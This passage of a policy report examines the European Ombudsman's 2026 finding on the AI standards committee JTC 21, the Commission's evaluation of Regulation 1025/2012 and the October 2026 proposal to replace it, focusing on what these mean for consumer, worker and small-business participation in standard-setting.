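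Depending on the response rate, the four groups' share of all experts could be very different from their share of respondents. Suppose JTC 21 had 200 experts and 100 answered, including 55 from the four groups. Those groups would make up 55% of respondents, but anywhere between 27.5% and 77.5% of all experts. People who care about inclusiveness may also be more likely to answer a questionnaire from a group with that name, which would raise the four groups' share of respondents.

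The combined figure also does not show how many experts represent consumers or workers, because it includes public authorities and academics, who may well defend the public interest but do not represent either group. "Independents" is the most doubtful category because it could include both a retired engineer with no clients and a self-employed consultant whose main client is a technology company. A few large companies could also dominate the discussion without employing half the experts, if they can pay people to attend every meeting and prepare text in advance, so the survey result does not rule out the charge of dominance.

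Publishing each expert's affiliation and each consultant's clients would settle much of this disagreement. Both sides could then count the same people and check a survey that the Commission has used to defend itself, though the published information would not show who has influence.

### No maladministration, but a call for openness

The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken "concrete steps" to keep the standards bodies accountable and gave their standards "meaningful substantive review" before approving them. She also noted that it was working to improve civil society's participation. In April, she had already credited the Commission with efforts to make the process inclusive and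 had turned her attention to transparency.

The European Ombudsman still saw room for improvement and encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to get the standards bodies to make their procedures more transparent. She also made a series of suggestions. Her press release two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), put this request in the headline rather than the finding in the Commission's favour.

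The finding clears the Commission of maladministration but does not confirm that JTC 21 is balanced, and the summary gives no figures on the committee's membership. The suggestions are not binding, so Corporate Europe Observatory still needs the Commission to press for the disclosure it requested, and CEN and CENELEC to agree to it.

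## What did the Commission's evaluation find, and what would its 2026 proposal change?

The Ombudsman could only encourage the Commission to press CEN and CENELEC for more openness, whereas a law could oblige them to be more open. The Commission had proposed a new law seven weeks before she closed her case, on 6 October 2026. The proposal would replace the 2012 regulation. It follows a June 2025 evaluation that dealt mostly with speed but also covered participation.

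### A "moderately effective" law

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) is dated 23 June 2025, the same day as the second AI request. The Commission presented the results to national delegations the next day, using slides reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Towards a future-proof EU Standardisation Regulation* (2025). Intellera Consulting, Fraunhofer ISI and Trinomics carried out the supporting study, and the Commission also drew on workshops and direct contacts with stakeholders. The evaluators had to rely on consultations, surveys and interviews to assess costs and benefits, and reported "significant data collection challenges".

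One aim of the 2012 regulation was adequate representation of small firms and societal groups. The evaluation found the regulation "moderately effective" in increasing their participation, but said their real impact "is often considered limited". It identified a lack of resources, capacity and skills as the main obstacles in a process that is complex and slow at national, European and international level. It also described the cost of sending experts as significant.

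The finding that impact is limited seems to rest on opinion, since the summary does not specify who holds that view and gives no count of proposals accepted or rejected. It is still a notable admission from the Commission, which relies on this system. The finding on skills is more contested, because national bodies in the 2024 peer review cited a lack of technical knowledge far more often than the stakeholders themselves did.

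The executive summary does not mention voting. The problems it identifies suggest a need for money and training, which would help a trade union that cannot send anyone to a meeting. It doesn't explain why groups that do attend have little effect. This may be because they have no vote or because companies outnumber them, and a vote would do little to solve the second problem.

EU grants pay for the four organisations' work on all standards, not only those for AI. They have reportedly averaged €1.65 million a year for SBS, €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC, or about €4.2 million in total. ETUC counts 14 to 17 experts in technical committees, so its grant comes to roughly €22,000 to €26,000 per expert, before deducting any office costs. ANEC (2025) confirmed that the paperwork attached to EU money keeps growing, though it said it had no choice but to accept this.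 In its evaluation, the Commission considered the reporting duties proportionate.

The evaluation was more critical of the system's speed. A harmonised standard takes six years on average, including three for drafting and building consensus. The causes listed in the evaluation included procedural hurdles, poor drafts, extra checks after Court of Justice rulings and too little use of digital tools, but not participation by societal groups. The evaluation also suggested that CEN, CENELEC and ETSI may have little incentive to change because the Commission can send its requests only to them.

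### What the consultation asked for

The Commission called for evidence in July 2025 and opened a public consultation on 24 September. The European Commission (2025) announced that the revision would make standard-setting faster and more responsive. In its introduction to the consultation, which ECOS (2025) included in its response, the Commission said the regulation had improved the delivery of harmonised standards but that "major challenges remain". The consultation closed on 17 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on upcoming revision of European Standardisation Regulation (1025/2012)*.

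CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* reports that ANEC wanted focused amendments rather than an overhaul, and clearer standardisation requests. It emphasised that the Commission should keep final responsibility for checking that standards comply with EU law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. It wanted a permanent multidisciplinary team inside the Commission to replace the consultants who now assess standards. Prioritising the Commission's check is sensible for an organisation without a vote, because the check comes after the ballot and can still stop a standard from gaining legal effect. ANEC also warned that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness.

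SBS (2025) asked for further improvements in inclusiveness and supported shared online tools for writing standards, which could make participation cheaper for small organisations. ETUC (2025) stressed that the regulation helps make products and services meet legal requirements, particularly on health and safety.

BEUC, the European consumer federation, had set out a longer list of demands before the consultation in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024). It wanted European stakeholder organisations to have the right to chair technical committees and enough public funding to do the work described in Article 5. It also wanted governments to designate and fund stakeholder organisations at national level, and to make draft standards easier to find and comment on during the public enquiry. National funding would address the weakest part of the present system, since the national committees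 prepare the votes.

Industry groups mostly defended the existing structure. In *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025), the digital industry association DIGITALEUROPE attributed the main problems to how the regulation had come to work in practice, not to the regulation itself. It wanted to strengthen existing forums, including one that brings together governments, standards bodies and civil society. Orgalim, which represents manufacturers of machinery and other technology, opposed adding more European standardisation organisations, arguing that this would spread industry's experts too thinly.

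German employers wanted the law to name them too. BDA's *Position paper on the planned revision of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2026) complained that Article 5 and several recitals address only employees, although standards increasingly cover matters such as human resource management. It argued that employers also represent the public interest. The complaint exaggerates how narrow the wording is, since Article 5 refers to "social stakeholders", but the EU-funded place for social interests does belong to ETUC. Employers can already reach national committees through their companies, so adding them to Article 5 would do little for the groups that the article was meant to help.

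The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) held a hearing on the revision on 3 March 2026. The EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026) lists speed, inclusivity and the use of standards to reach EU goals as its main themes. Guillaume Roty, who heads the Commission's standards policy unit, called the revision a core element of the Competitiveness Compass, the Commission's economic programme of January 2025. In the Compass, the Commission had promised to make standard-setting "faster and more accessible, in particular for SMEs and startups", a phrase that does not mention consumers or workers.

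### The proposal of October 2026

The Commission prepared an impact assessment this time, unlike for the 2022 amendment. It finished the assessment at the end of May, having recently consulted businesses, industry associations and standards organisations again, according to KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*. The Commission expects its measures to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Bonini (2026), in *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento*, put the expected savings at €300 million a year.

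Two other accounts describe parts of the proposal that matter to societal groups. SBS and two other small-business associations, SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation (EBC), responded in a statement published as EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). A Greek organisation for open technologies covered the transparency rules in ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026). Together, the three accounts point to these changes:

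| Subject | 2012 regulation, as amended | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Participation (Article 5) | European standardisation organisations must "encourage and facilitate" it | Stronger duties for European and national bodies, also covering academia and public authorities |
| Stakeholder organisations (Annex III) | A role in policy development and at five stages of a standard's life | Apparently a narrower role, tied to requested standards; the organisations move to Annex II |
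| Recipients of requests | CEN, CENELEC and ETSI | Other "designated" standards organisations as well |
| Names of participants | No duty to publish them for each standard | A public list of the stakeholders who take part in each standard |
| Access to finished standards | Court rulings require free access to standards that form part of EU law | Free access through dedicated repositories |

The duty on national bodies could be the most important change for consumers and workers. Article 5 now binds only the European organisations, although the national bodies cast the votes. In 2022 ETUC tried and failed to make balance inside those bodies a condition for deciding on requested standards. The new duty would move towards this, but its strength depends on the exact verb and on what happens to a body that ignores it. EUbusiness mentions "accountability requirements" but describes no sanction.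 The 2022 amendment had an effective sanction: an organisation that broke its voting rule could receive no more standardisation requests.

Neither EUbusiness's report on the proposal nor the small-business statement mentions voting. This omission is not evidence that the Commission wants either to keep the three decisions reserved to national bodies or to open them up. In 2022, much depended on single words such as "exclusively" and "execution", which short summaries rarely include.

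The accounts also give little detail on who would qualify for the new Annex II. The small-business groups welcomed the fact that the proposal "broadly" upholds the current framework for inclusiveness, which suggests continuity but does not establish that every criterion survives. They were less happy with the role it gives to European organisations representing small firms, which seems to cover only participation "in the development of requested standards and standardisation deliverables", a limit that the present Article 5 does not contain.

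This narrower role might make little difference to the AI Act at first, since the Commission requested the standards that matter most. The larger loss would be in the European standards that it did not request. Some of these may later become the starting point for a requested standard, after much of the wording is settled. If the limit applies equally to ANEC and ETUC, they would then have to argue for changes to a text that they had no protected role in writing.

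The three associations asked the EU to keep funding the stakeholder organisations and small firms' experts. They warned that free access to standards would create costs elsewhere in the system, and they did not want the money for participation to cover them. CEN and CENELEC's members earn money by selling standards, so the concern is plausible. Free access would still let a consumer association check what a finished standard requires without buying it.

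The list of participants is directly relevant to the dispute over JTC 21. According to ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ, the three existing European organisations and any newly designated ones would have to publish it. The list would address much of Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint if it named each expert's employer. If it named only the national body that sent the expert, it would add almost nothing to what the Commission can already see on the standards bodies' platform. Even a full list would not reveal consultants' clients unless the rules also required their disclosure.

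### What faster procedures could do to participation

Drafting and consensus-building take three years on average, and the other steps take another three, so meeting the Commission's four-year target would mean cutting two years. If drafting still took three years, all the other steps would have to fit into one. Otherwise the Commission would have to shorten drafting, the stage at which societal groups have most influence. Better digital tools could save time without excluding anyone, but a strict deadline would give a committee a reason to stop discussing an objection.

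The urgency of the requested AI standards has limited other work in a small way. On 30 September 2025, the Technical Boards postponed the registration of any new JTC 21 project not directly linked to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's newsletter (2025). The pause was to last until the public enquiry on the requested standards was complete, including the handling of comments. It freed experts for the urgent drafts, which may have helped organisations with few people, but it also stopped anyone from starting a project on a subject outside the request.

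Common specifications would bypass the committees because the Commission adopts them itself. ANEC and ETUC would lose their place in the drafting, and national standardisation bodies would lose their votes. Societal groups might even do better if the Commission consulted them properly, because they would no longer face a ballot in which only others can vote. In *Common Specifications*, the Swedish trade board Kommerskollegium called for clearer safeguards on transparency and inclusiveness when the Commission prepares and drafts such specifications, and wanted their use limited to well-defined exceptional cases.

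The Commission describes common specifications as a targeted fallback, but has also proposed rules for them in Omnibus IV, a separate package of changes to EU law. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ notes that the two procedures differ. A European Parliament summary of Omnibus IV describes a power to adopt implementing acts that would last only until the revised standardisation law enters into force. The Parliament could object to a common specification by sending a detailed explanation, which the Commission would have to assess. Consumer groups would again need someone else to object for them.

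The proposal would also allow interim documents to support claims of conformity before the full standard is finished. SMEunited's president welcomed this because small firms could gain legal certainty sooner. The value of the change for societal groups depends on how many chances they get to comment on the interim text, because companies that have already built their products around it will have a reason to resist later changes.

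Requests to other standards organisations could help or hinder civil society participation. EUbusiness says these organisations would contribute to technical work where needs are urgent or highly specialised. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ sees the requests as a way to involve the right people from the start, especially in software, where many important standards come from bodies that EU law does not recognise. Some of these bodies might admit a consumer organisation as a full member, as ETSI does, but direct membership also lets in large companies, and the Commission complained in 2022 about their voting power at ETSI. Civil society groups would also have more bodies to send experts to, and ETUC already cannot cover all the existing committees. The small-business associations fear fragmentation if the Commission uses these bodies as more than a last resort.

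### Early reactions

Supporters of open-source software were among the first to welcome the proposal. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) called it a step in the right direction on behalf of OpenForum Europe. The organisation expects open-source organisations and communities to benefit significantly. These communities are part of civil society in a broad sense, but their interests may differ from those of consumers or workers.

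The small-business associations have been more guarded. On 8 October they supported the aim of a faster and more digital system but wanted changes so that it did not "roll back" some of the improvements made since 2012. They were concerned that the Commission treats standards mainly as a means of complying with EU law, whereas small firms also need them to compete and grow. They followed this on 3 December with SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which welcomes the Commission's objectives and calls for stronger representation of small firms.

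The European Parliament and the Council must now examine the proposal and can change it before adoption. The 2022 amendment took just over 17 months from proposal to application. At that pace, the new regulation would apply from about March 2028, but it will probably take longer because it replaces the whole law, while the 2022 amendment added a paragraph. The current AI request expires in February 2027, so CEN and CENELEC will almost certainly finish the first AI standards under the existing rules, unless the work falls much further behind.
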